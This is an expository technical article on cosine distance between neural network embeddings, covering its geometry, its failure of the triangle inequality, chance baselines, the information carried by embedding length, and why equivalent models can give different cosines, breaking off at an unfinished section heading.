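# Cosine distance between neural network representations: what it measures, and why it fails as a training objective on its own

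## What cosine distance measures

Cosine distance measures how much two vectors differ in direction, regardless of their lengths. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In machine learning, the vectors usually come from a neural network, and the distance between them estimates how different the two inputs are. Search, clustering and recommendation systems rely on it. In *Semantics at an Angle*, Kisung You (2025) traces its use to document retrieval in the 1970s, when the SMART system represented each text as a list of word counts. Researchers later applied it to word embeddings and image networks.

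### Networks and the vectors they produce

A neural network is a chain of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function (*PRAISE*, 2026). The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. For a given input, the outputs of a hidden layer's units, listed in order, form a vector, which the next layer transforms.

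An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an input into a vector, and an embedding is the vector it produces. For instance, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns a piece of text into 1,536 numbers. Nobody decides in advance what each number stands for. People interpret an embedding by where it lies relative to others. OpenAI's guide to these models, *Vector embeddings*, tells users to read a smaller distance between embeddings as greater relatedness.

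Training sets a network's weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. In the simplest case, the loss is the gap between the network's prediction and the right answer. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. *The New Associationism* (2026) stresses that this procedure is the same whether people supply the right answers or a program generates them. Self-supervised learning uses this to train on unlabelled data, with a signal made from the data itself. Often that signal is a positive pair, two inputs that should receive similar embeddings, such as two crops of one image. Cosine distance can be part of the loss in such training, and it can also be used to compare embeddings afterwards.

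### Definitions and a worked example

Take two vectors x and y with d coordinates each. Their dot product x·y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates: x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d. The norm ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Dividing a vector by its norm leaves a vector of length one that points the same way, so every vector except zero splits into a length and a direction. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two directions:

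cosine similarity(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) = cos θ

where θ is the angle between x and y. It runs from −1 to 1, and cosine distance is one minus it. If either vector is zero, the formula divides by zero and the angle does not exist. (Sample code in Google's *Embeddings*, the documentation for its Gemini embedding models, returns a similarity of 0 in that case. That is a convention.)

Let a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3), with norms 5, 10 and 5. By Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance ‖x − y‖, c is nearer to a than b is, but by cosine distance b is nearer.

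| Pair | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a and b | 50 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| a and c | 24 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.41 |

The vector b is twice a, so the two point in the same direction and their cosine distance is 0. The vector c has the same length as a and ends close to it, but points about 16 degrees away. Cosine distance is sensible for word counts because, as Schubert (2021) explains in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, repeating a document's contents several times multiplies its counts without substantially changing its information. For other vectors, the norm may carry information worth keeping.

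*Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (Kulkarni, 2026) gives a toy example in which "cancer therapy" sits at (1, 0), "tumor treatment" at (0.8, 0.6) and "weather forecast" at (0, 1). The first phrase has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the second and 0 with the third. Kulkarni picked these vectors by hand. The formula would still return values if the phrases were in the wrong places, so the comparison is only as good as the encoder that places them.

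### The link to Euclidean distance

The two measures stop disagreeing once every vector has length one. Expanding the square of the straight-line distance gives

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x·y

On the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of norm one, the first two terms are each 1 and the dot product is the cosine similarity. So

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ = 2 × cosine distance.

In the example, scaling to length one turns a into (0.6, 0.8) and c into (0.8, 0.6). Their difference is (−0.2, 0.2), whose squared length is 0.08, twice the cosine distance of 0.04. Scaled b equals scaled a, so b is now nearest to a by Euclidean distance as well.

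For vectors of length one, Euclidean distance is the square root of twice the cosine distance. Doubling and taking the square root both preserve order, so the two distances rank candidates identically, and a search for the ten nearest neighbours returns the same ten with either. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) states this as a formal corollary. OpenAI, whose embeddings have length one, recommends cosine similarity in its guide but adds that the choice "typically doesn't matter much".

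Users can accidentally undo this normalization by truncating an embedding. Google's models let users keep only the first 768 or 1,536 of an embedding's 3,072 coordinates, which generally reduces a unit vector's length below one. The newer gemini-embedding-2 rescales the truncated vector automatically. With gemini-embedding-001, users must rescale it themselves, or a plain dot product will no longer equal the cosine.

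Euclidean distances between points tend to bunch together as the number of coordinates grows. Schubert points out that cosine distances do too, because on unit vectors they are Euclidean distances in another form. He therefore calls it a myth that cosine suits high-dimensional data better, while a paper by You credits cosine similarity with making relative distinctions more meaningful there. The identity settles most of this dispute in Schubert's favor. Where cosine does beat Euclidean distance on raw vectors, the gain comes from discarding length.

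Cosine distance and angle rank pairs of vectors in the same order but space them differently. Cosine distance is 0.015 at 10 degrees, 0.293 at 45 and 1 at 90. For small angles it is roughly θ²/2, with θ in radians, so halving a small angle divides the distance by four. A threshold or average computed in one measure therefore can't be used unchanged in the other. Small distances are also hard to compute accurately, because subtracting a cosine very close to 1 from 1 loses most of the significant digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, two vectors a hundredth of a degree apart can have a computed distance of exactly 0.

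### The triangle inequality

Cosine distance is not a metric. A metric is never negative, is zero only between identical objects, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so going from x to y through z is never shorter than going directly. Cosine distance is never negative and is the same in both directions, but it can be zero between different vectors, such as a and b above. Using only unit vectors fixes this, but the triangle inequality still fails.

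Cosine distance, defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, can violate the triangle inequality. For example, three unit vectors can lie in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, so each neighbouring pair is 0.293 apart. The outer pair is at right angles, so its distance is 1. The two smaller distances add up to 0.586, which is less than the distance between the outer pair.

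Cosine distance violates the triangle inequality because the curve 1 − cos θ starts flat and steepens up to 90 degrees, so one large turn gives a larger distance than two small turns that add up to it. van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, prove that any function of the angle with this shape near zero violates the inequality. The angle itself satisfies it (45 + 45 = 90), and so does the straight-line distance between the unit vectors (0.765 + 0.765 > 1.414).

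This matters in practice for search. Many search indexes group items around a reference item z and use the triangle inequality to skip whole groups. Suppose the query lies at 0 degrees, z at 90 and some item y at 45, and the user wants everything within a cosine distance of 0.5. The query is 1 away from z, and y is 0.293 away from z. If the inequality held, y would have to be at least 0.707 from the query, and the index would skip it. In fact y is 0.293 from the query and belongs in the results. An index can avoid the error by working with the angle, but inverse cosines are slow to compute, so Schubert derives an equivalent bound directly on similarities:

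sim(x, y) ≥ sim(x, z) · sim(z, y) − √((1 − sim(x, z)²)(1 − sim(z, y)²))

For the three vectors above, with z now the middle one, the right-hand side is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which equals the similarity of the outer pair.

The angle between vectors can place one word close to two unrelated words while satisfying the triangle inequality, which cosine distance violates. The blog post *Cosine similarity does not satisfy the triangle inequality* suggests that perhaps a measure of meaning should not obey the inequality, because "lion" is close to "king" as a symbol and to "house cat" as an animal, yet "king" and "house cat" have little to do with each other. The argument is appealing, but it does not favour cosine distance over the angle. If "king" is at 0 degrees, "lion" at 45 and "house cat" at 90, then "lion" is 45 degrees from each of the other words, and those two angles add up to the 90 degrees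 between "king" and "house cat", as the inequality allows.

### Pearson correlation

Pearson correlation, the usual measure of how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, is the cosine similarity of the two lists after subtracting each list's mean from its entries. Both measures are unaffected by a change of scale, but correlation is also unaffected by adding a constant to every coordinate. For example, the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and a correlation of 1.

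Cosine similarity and correlation can differ greatly. The vectors a = (3, 4) and c = (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the coordinates of each have a mean of 3.5. Subtracting that mean from each coordinate leaves (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which point in opposite directions, so the correlation is −1. This example is extreme because centring puts all two-coordinate vectors on a single line. The two measures nearly coincide for an embedding with hundreds of coordinates whose mean is close to zero. Subtracting the average embedding of a whole dataset is a separate operation from subtracting the mean of one vector's coordinates, and it has different effects.

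### What chance alone produces

Whether a cosine similarity of 0.2 is low depends on the similarity between unrelated vectors. The simplest baseline is the similarity between two random directions.

No direction on the sphere is special, so we can assume that one of the two vectors lies along the first axis, called the "north pole" in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). The cosine similarity is then the first coordinate of the other vector. That coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same mean, so each averages 1/d. The cosine similarity of two random directions therefore has mean 0, variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) derives the same figures from the weaker assumption that swapping coordinates or flipping their signs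 leaves the distribution of the vectors unchanged.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Three standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 384 | 0.051 | 0.153 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.108 |
| 1,536 | 0.026 | 0.077 |
| 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.054 |

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, about 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine similarity between −0.108 and 0.108, so a similarity of 0.2 is more than five standard deviations from the mean, though it would be unremarkable in two dimensions. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that in d dimensions the probability density of an angle θ between random directions is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). When d = 2, the exponent is zero and every angle from 0 to 180 degrees is equally likely. When d = 768, the density at 80 degrees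 is less than a hundred-thousandth of the density at 90.

The threshold of 0.108 applies to one pair chosen in advance. A thousand random vectors make about half a million pairs, and some of those will exceed it by chance. In 768 dimensions, the closest pair should have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.17, according to the limit law that Cai and colleagues derive for the smallest angle. Anyone who reports the closest match from a large collection needs to compare it with this higher figure.

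The baseline also assumes that the vectors are independent and favour no direction. Subtracting the vectors' common mean can break independence, because it makes them sum to roughly zero. Three such vectors of similar length form angles near 120 degrees. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that 120 degrees is the proper comparison in that case, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.5 rather than the 0 expected for independent vectors.

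Real embeddings often violate the second assumption. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) therefore keeps the random-direction line at 0.108 as a rough reference and adds a test based on the embeddings themselves. The study examined whether embeddings shift in a shared direction when a language model rewrites human passages. Its test reversed the sign of randomly chosen shifts, recomputed the alignment, and repeated this 1,000 times. The reversals remove any consistent direction from human to machine text but preserve the lengths of the shifts and the lopsidedness of the space, so the recomputed scores show how much alignment that encoder produces by chance.

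## Why length is ignored, and what is lost

Comparing vectors by direction alone makes sense when their length reflects something irrelevant, such as the size of a document. In other cases the length carries information, and cosine distance discards it.

### Word counts

Ignoring length is easiest to justify for word counts, where the practice began. Suppose a search engine counts the words "apple", "pie" and "oven". The query "apple pie" becomes (1, 1, 0), and the engine compares it with three documents.

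| Document | Counts | Euclidean distance | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article on apple pie | (20, 20, 10) | 28.7 | 40 | 0.94 |
| One-line note about an oven | (0, 0, 1) | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Long cookbook | (30, 30, 900) | 901 | 60 | 0.05 |

Euclidean distance ranks the oven note first because the note is nearly as short as the query. The dot product ranks the cookbook first because a long book has higher word counts. Cosine similarity ranks the article first because its mix of words is closest to the query's.

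Ignoring length works here because we know that it reflects word count. The drawback is that the cookbook may contain an excellent recipe for apple pie, but the rest of its text brings its similarity down to 0.05. You argues that cosine also suits modern sentence embeddings, whose norms can vary for reasons unrelated to meaning. That has to be checked for each encoder, since the norm of a learned embedding has no fixed relation to word count.

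### Normalization layers

Most modern language models contain normalization layers, which rescale a hidden vector before the next layer receives it. A common kind divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, so the vector's original length doesn't affect the next layer's input. This seems a good reason to compare hidden vectors by direction alone.

A hidden vector's length can affect later layers even in models that normalize each layer's input. In many of these models, each layer receives a normalized copy of the hidden vector but adds its output to the original, unnormalized vector. The longer the original is, the less a given update turns it. An update of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 2 turns it by 27 degrees, but the same update turns a vector of length 10 by only 6 degrees. Two hidden vectors with a cosine distance of 0 can therefore point in different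 directions one layer later. Normalization layers also usually multiply each coordinate by its own learned weight, which changes the angles between vectors, so the cosine between two raw hidden vectors only approximates the cosine between the inputs that the next layer receives.

### Training on unit vectors

Many encoders, including SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images, and CLIP, which matches images with captions, are trained with a loss that depends only on the direction of the embedding. Changing an embedding's length cannot reduce this loss, so training does not directly reward the network for storing information in the length. Bouhsine argues that cosine is sound for embeddings trained at unit length, and that problems come from comparing embeddings with a measure other than the one used in training.

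Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, show how much a mismatch can hurt search performance. They removed the final layer of E5, a text encoder, which scales every embedding to length one. They then trained the encoder further with dot products on 82,000 pairs of questions and passages, and tested it on BEIR, a collection of search tasks. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The encoder without the layer scored 26.0, while a version that kept the layer and was trained with cosine scored 45.6.

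The altered encoder also no longer organized its embeddings by direction. On a small validation set, ranking by dot product scored 94.4, but ranking the same embeddings by cosine scored 22.7.

More training data recovered some of the lost performance. With 503,000 training queries, a version that normalized the documents but not the queries reached 39.4 on BEIR, still below cosine's 44.5. On BRIGHT, a set of harder searches that require reasoning, it overtook cosine, scoring 10.7 to 9.2. So cosine is the right measure for E5 as its developers built it, but unit length is not necessarily the best design for search.

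### Keeping a softmax stable

A softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Many training losses apply a softmax to similarities. InfoNCE, for example, trains the encoder to distinguish an input's positive partner from unrelated inputs, called negatives.

A softmax exponentiates its scores, so its output is very sensitive to their scale. If two candidates have cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the query, a softmax gives the first a probability of 0.55. If every vector had length 10, the dot products would be 80 and 60, and the first candidate's probability would be within two billionths of 1. The pair would then contribute almost nothing to training if the first candidate were correct, and would produce a very large loss if it were wrong.

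Normalizing the vectors keeps their similarities between −1 and 1. The designer can then use the temperature, the number by which the similarities are divided, to set how strongly the probabilities favor the most similar candidate. At a temperature of 0.05, the first candidate's probability is 0.98.

The evidence for this benefit is mixed. When Feng and Watanabe trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a general-purpose language model, on the same 82,000 pairs, dot products scored only 15.4 on BEIR, against 42.6 for cosine. That fits the stability argument, although the experiment does not show that the softmax was the cause. With Contriever, an encoder already trained for search, dot products worked well and were less sensitive to temperature than cosine. Across four temperatures from 0.1 to 0.025, the BEIR score stayed between 43.0 and 43.5 with dot products but ranged from 35.6 to 43.0 with cosine. A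 likely reason is that an encoder that can change its norms can adjust the sharpness during training, whereas one restricted to unit vectors relies on the designer to set it.

### Length as a sign of familiarity

The norm can become informative even when the loss ignores it. Kulkarni mentions confidence as one quantity that length might encode. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) tested this on image encoders in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*. They used SimCLR, which pulls positive pairs together and pushes unrelated images apart, and SimSiam, which doesn't push unrelated images apart. Both methods compare embeddings by cosine, so the researchers measured each embedding's norm before normalization.

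The researchers first trained encoders on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The representations of new photographs from those classes had slightly smaller norms on average than those of the training images. Representations of photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, had much smaller norms. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10.

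Longer embeddings were also easier to classify. Draganov and colleagues sorted images into 20 groups by embedding norm and classified each image by the labels of its nearest neighbours under cosine similarity. Accuracy rose with the norm for both methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Although cosine similarity ignores the norm, the norm helped to predict whether the classification would be correct.

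The norm, or length, of an image's embedding also tracked how uncertain people were about the image's label. In one version of CIFAR-10, about 50 people labelled each test image, and they agreed more often on images with longer embeddings. In other versions, several people labelled each training image, and their consensus was more often correct when the embedding was longer.

A gradient step on a cosine loss moves an embedding at right angles to itself, which lengthens it. According to the researchers, images that resemble many others in the training set receive more of these updates, so their embeddings end up longer than those of unusual images.

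A simulation supports this account. The researchers generated points from four classes and trained a small network to group them with a version of InfoNCE. Embeddings in crowded regions ended up longer, and none in the densest regions were short. In a second run, about half the points came from one class, a quarter from another, and so on. The common classes ended up with longer embeddings than the rare ones.

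The second run also suggests that the norm measures familiarity more directly than confidence. Familiar images are usually easier to classify, but an encoder could give long embeddings to a group of images just because the training set contains too many of them. Draganov and colleagues leave open how well the norm predicts either accuracy or novelty.

An encoder produces all its embeddings with the same weights, so it cannot lengthen each one independently, and the norms of SimSiam's embeddings sometimes shrank during training. A norm of 6 therefore means little by itself, and users need to compare it with the norms of the training images. They also need the raw embeddings, since a service that returns only unit vectors has discarded their lengths.

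### Length in search

In search, vector length can directly affect the results. A search system compares one query q with many documents d, and it can normalize the query vector, the document vectors, both or neither, which gives four possible scores. Feng and Watanabe trained Contriever with each score on the 82,000 pairs and averaged the results over three runs.

| Normalized side | Score | BEIR | BRIGHT |
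| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both (cosine) | cos θ | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| Query only | ‖d‖ cos θ | 44.0 | 12.7 |
| Document only | ‖q‖ cos θ | 42.5 | 9.8 |
| Neither (dot product) | ‖q‖ ‖d‖ cos θ | 43.5 | 12.5 |

Of the two vector lengths, only the document's can change the order of the results. The query's length, ‖q‖, multiplies every document's score by the same positive number, which leaves the order unchanged, but document lengths vary. Suppose document A has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the query, while document B has length 1.5 and a similarity of 0.6. Cosine similarity ranks A first, but multiplying each similarity by the document's length gives A a score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.9, so B moves ahead.

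When trained with only the query normalized, Contriever learned to give relevant documents in BRIGHT longer embeddings than irrelevant ones, by an average of 1.2 standard deviations. On BEIR the average difference was almost zero, although it was large on some of the datasets. Keeping the length of document embeddings also made results worse on some datasets, such as BEIR's ArguAna, where it scored 43.3 and cosine scored 49.7.

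Query length can still matter during training. When only the documents are normalized, each query's scores are multiplied by ‖q‖, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ‖q‖. A longer query embedding therefore sharpens the softmax and receives larger updates, so the encoder can weight queries differently. This explains how normalizing only the documents could improve the directions of the embeddings and beat cosine on BEIR (42.5 to 41.0), even though both scores rank a given set of embeddings identically.

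Keeping the length of the document vectors also improved question answering. Feng and Watanabe gave a language model the top five documents from each search and asked it questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. It answered 40.2% correctly when the search kept document vector length, compared with 32.3% when the search used cosine.

The temperature accounts for part of cosine's deficit. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.05, which gave cosine its best results on searches similar to the training data. Cosine did better on BEIR and BRIGHT at lower temperatures. In a separate comparison across several temperatures, cosine trailed the query-normalized score at 0.05 by 3.7 points on BEIR and 5.9 on BRIGHT. With each method at its best temperature, the gaps shrink to 1.1 and 3.5 points. The query-normalized score's advantage therefore looks solid on BRIGHT but is small on BEIR.

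### When cosine does better

Keeping length helps only if the encoder learns to use it, and that seems to require a good starting point. When Feng and Watanabe trained the Contriever network from random weights, cosine scored 24.4 on BEIR. Normalizing only the documents gave 21.1, normalizing only the queries gave 15.5, and the plain dot product gave 13.4.

Trained on 82,000 pairs, Qwen scored about the same on BEIR with cosine as with only the documents normalized (42.6 against 42.7), and higher with cosine on BRIGHT (10.4 against 9.8). With 503,000 training queries, normalizing only the documents did better than cosine on both BEIR (45.3 against 44.8) and BRIGHT (13.5 against 11.1). The two scores that keep document length were still far behind. This model benefited only from the freedom to vary query length during training.

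Cosine also does well when the two inputs play the same role. Feng and Watanabe call a task functionally symmetric if its training loss and evaluation together treat the two inputs as interchangeable. They predict that cosine will work better on symmetric tasks, and that a score that keeps some information about length will work better on the rest. They tested this on six kinds of task.

| Task | Symmetric? | Result |
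| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | Yes: swapping the sentences must not change the score | Cosine and dot product tied |
| Matching images and captions (CLIP) | Yes: the loss runs in both directions | Cosine won |
| Filling in missing facts, such as the capital of a country | Yes: the evaluation averages both directions | Cosine won 14 of 16 settings, Euclidean distance 2 |
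| Text search | No | Keeping some length usually won, but not with E5 or with Qwen on little data |
| Classifying images from a few examples per class | No | Normalizing only the class vector won 9 of 11 settings |
| Recommending films to users | No | Keeping some length won 6 of 8 settings and tied 2 |

The results broadly fit the prediction, but the support is uneven. The film-recommendation results depend heavily on temperature. On the larger film dataset, cosine scored 5.46 at its best temperature, and the best score from any method was 5.50. The image-classification results are averages over four temperatures, which disadvantages cosine if it needs a well-chosen temperature.

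Symmetry alone cannot explain why cosine should beat the plain dot product, since both are symmetric. It does rule out normalizing only one input, because the score would then change when the inputs are swapped. On sentence similarity, for instance, normalizing only one input cut Contriever's correlation with human ratings from 0.79 to about 0.4.

Feng and Watanabe trained versions of CLIP without normalizing the embeddings. When the loss ran in both directions, from images to captions and from captions to images, the embeddings of correct captions ended up about as long as those of incorrect ones. When it ran only from images to captions, the embeddings of correct captions were about 0.6 standard deviations longer. A two-way loss may therefore prevent length from becoming a useful signal, in which case cosine distance would lose little by ignoring it.

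## When equivalent models give different cosines

Cosine similarity compares the directions of embeddings, but training doesn't always determine those directions. Two models can therefore make identical predictions and still give very different cosine similarities for the same pair of inputs. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus proved this for a common kind of recommender system (*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, 2024). The same problem affects some of the vectors inside language models.

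### Rescaling without changing predictions

Matrix factorization is a method for predicting which items a user will choose. The model gives every user and every item a vector, and the dot product of the two vectors is the predicted score. People then often use the cosine between two item vectors to judge how alike the items are. The argument against doing so has four steps:

1. The training loss depends on the vectors only through the dot products between users and items.
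2. We can multiply one coordinate of every item vector by some number and divide the same coordinate of every user vector by it. All the dot products stay the same.
3. The rescaled model therefore has the same predictions and the same loss, so nothing in the loss favours either version.
4. Rescaling one coordinate and not the others changes the angles between items, and also those between users.

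Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). We shrink their second coordinate tenfold and enlarge the users' second coordinate tenfold.

| | Original | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) |
| Users | (3, 2) and (3, −2) | (3, 20) and (3, −20) |
| First user's scores for the items | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
| Cosine between the items | 0 | 0.98 |
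| Cosine between the users | 0.38 | −0.96 |

The items now look almost identical and the users almost opposite, although every prediction is the same. Shrinking the first coordinate instead would give the items a cosine of −0.98, and other scaling factors would give every value in between. The cosine between a user and an item can change too. For the first user and the first item, it falls from 0.98 to 0.25, while their dot product stays at 5.

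Rotating all the vectors together also preserves the dot products, but rotations don't change angles, so they do no harm.

### Which models have this freedom

Step 1 can fail if the loss includes a penalty on the vectors themselves. Designers add such penalties, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise. Let X be a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model has two further tables, A and B, each with one row of k numbers per item. The rows of B are the item vectors. A user's vector is the sum of the rows of A for the items that the user has consumed, so the user vectors are the rows of XA and the predictions are XABᵀ. Steck and colleagues compare two losses:

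Product penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the product penalty, the loss depends on A and B only through ABᵀ, where the rescaling cancels. With separate penalties, the rescaling changes the loss. For the first user and the two items above, it raises the sum of squares from 17 to 411. The separate penalties are lowest when, for each coordinate, the users' entries and the items' entries have the same sum of squares. This fixes the scale, so the solutions can differ only by rotations.

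In linear models, the product penalty is equivalent to training on inputs with random entries removed. Steck and colleagues report that models trained with it have predicted held-out data better than models trained with separate penalties, so someone who chooses the more accurate model may end up with the one whose cosines are arbitrary.

The problem can be severe when k equals the number of items. Suppose eleven people use a film service with two films. Nine watched both, one watched only the first and one watched only the second, so the two columns of X have a cosine of 0.9. With k = 2 and λ = 1, the best ABᵀ keeps 95% of what the two films' audiences have in common and 50% of what distinguishes them. The loss is the same whether the factors 0.95 and 0.5 go into A, into B or into both.

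| Where the factors go | Film vectors | Cosine between the films |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All in A | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 0 |
| Split equally | (0.69, 0.50) and (0.69, −0.50) | 0.31 |
| All in B | (0.67, 0.35) and (0.67, −0.35) | 0.57 |

Steck and colleagues call the outcome in the top row "quite a bizarre result". When the model has as many dimensions as items and A takes all the factors, the item vectors are perpendicular whatever the data contain, so any two different items have a cosine of zero. In this example, the two films have a cosine of zero even though their audiences are nearly the same.

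Separate penalties give a single cosine for each λ, but its value changes with λ. The formula that Steck and colleagues give for this case puts the cosine between the films at 0.63 when λ is close to 0 and 0.77 when λ is 0.5. The cosine is 1 when λ is 1, because the penalty has then removed everything that distinguishes the films. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the scaling these penalties determine is good for judging similarity.

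### The simulation and the suggested remedies

To see what happens with fewer dimensions than items, Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items. Each item belonged to one of five clusters, and each user preferred some clusters to others. They trained models with 50-dimensional vectors and checked whether the item cosines recovered the clusters. Three ways of rescaling the model trained with the product penalty gave very different patterns of similarity, and the model trained with separate penalties gave another.

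Steck and colleagues chose simulated data because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity to test against, and they judged the patterns by eye without scoring them. The simulation therefore shows that moderate rescalings matter, but not how often ordinary training produces a bad one. They proved their results only for linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, since different layers may be regularized differently, but they did not test this.

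They suggest training the model on cosine similarity from the start, or computing cosines from the predictions XABᵀ, which rescaling does not change. In the film example, the two columns of predictions have a cosine of 0.97 regardless of where the scaling factors are placed. They also suggest correcting for the popularity of items before or during training, because normalizing the vectors afterwards does not do this well.

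### Training on the unit sphere

Bouhsine accepts the result and proposes fixing the problem by keeping every item vector at length one throughout training. Normalizing the vectors only after training does not fix it, because scaling them to length one leaves their cosines unchanged. For example, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98 both before and after scaling.

Bouhsine's Proposition 8 states that this constraint removes the freedom to rescale, because any rescaling other than one that changes nothing would push at least one item off the sphere, provided that the items don't all lie in a smaller subspace. The proof correctly shows that if an item keeps its length, the changes in its squared coordinates must add up to zero. But the next step, that each change must be zero, doesn't follow, because an increase in one squared coordinate can cancel a decrease in another.

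The items (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) are a counterexample. They span the plane and their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 gives (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5), which still have length one but have a cosine of 0.5. Dividing the users' coordinates by the same factors keeps every prediction unchanged, and Bouhsine's constraint applies only to the items. More generally, the factors √(1 + t) and √(1 − t) give a cosine of t for any t between −1 and 1, so the constraint does not narrow the range of possible cosines for these two items.

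Adding items can make the proposition true. Each item gives one equation that the k scaling factors must satisfy, and k independent equations force every factor to be 1. The two items above give the same equation because their squared coordinates are the same. A third item at (1, 0) would force the first factor to be 1, and the original equation would then force the second to be 1 as well.

A loss that depends only on dot products between users and items allows any invertible linear map (multiplication by a matrix that another matrix can undo), not just rescaling. Any such map can be built from a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation. A map M changes an item's squared length from bᵀb to bᵀMᵀMb, and in k dimensions the symmetric matrix MᵀM has k(k + 1)/2 separate entries. Fixing the items' lengths therefore rules out everything except rotations and reflections, which leave cosines unchanged,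 only if there are at least that many items in general position (with no special relation among their coordinates). Two dimensions need 3 items and 50 dimensions need 1,275. The simulation by Steck and colleagues had 1,000 items in 50 dimensions, so holding its items on the sphere would still have allowed other maps.

Contrastive encoders such as CLIP are less vulnerable to this problem because they normalize both sides and train on far more inputs. Bouhsine's practical advice is therefore better supported than the proof.

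Bouhsine also proposes an "alignment principle", by which a metric is meaningful exactly when the training objective "is invariant to (or explicitly constrains against)" the changes that affect the metric. As worded, this makes cosine meaningful under the product penalty, the case the rule should exclude, because that penalty is invariant to rescaling and cosine is not. A better version would be that any change to the embeddings that leaves the loss unchanged must also leave the cosines unchanged. Even this guarantees only that each cosine has a definite value. In the film example with separate penalties, the cosine is definite for each λ, but it can be 0.63 or 1 depending on λ.

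### Next-word prediction

A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector h. It also stores an output vector w for each word in its vocabulary (strictly, for each token, which may be part of a word). The score of a word is the dot product h·w, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hidden vectors and output vectors thus play the parts of users and items. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the following change preserves every probability, for any invertible matrix M and any constant vector c:

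w → Mw + c,  h → (M⁻¹)ᵀh

The matrices cancel in the dot product. The constant c adds the same amount to every word's score, so it doesn't change the softmax output, but it does change cosines. For example, adding (10, 0) to both (1, 1) and (1, −1) raises their cosine from 0 to 0.98 without any rescaling.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that models of this kind with exactly the same probabilities can differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that their vectors vary in every dimension. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, note that GPT-2 easily has enough tokens for this condition, with about 50,000 of them and far fewer dimensions. They also prove that models with nearly the same probabilities need not be related by a linear map. In their construction, two models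 assign the same set of output vectors to the tokens in different ways. As the output vectors get longer, their predictions converge, but no linear map relates the models' hidden vectors.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the hidden vectors of a small trained digit classifier by an invertible matrix and adjusted the final layer to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two inputs changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average Jaccard overlap (the number of entries in both lists divided by the number in either) of 0.72. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about eight entries, so about two in ten neighbours changed, not 28% as Cain concludes.

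In a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, applying a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of images. Rotations did not change any nearest neighbours. Cain chose these matrices, so the experiments show how equivalent models could differ, not how much two training runs would differ.

### Where transformers have this freedom

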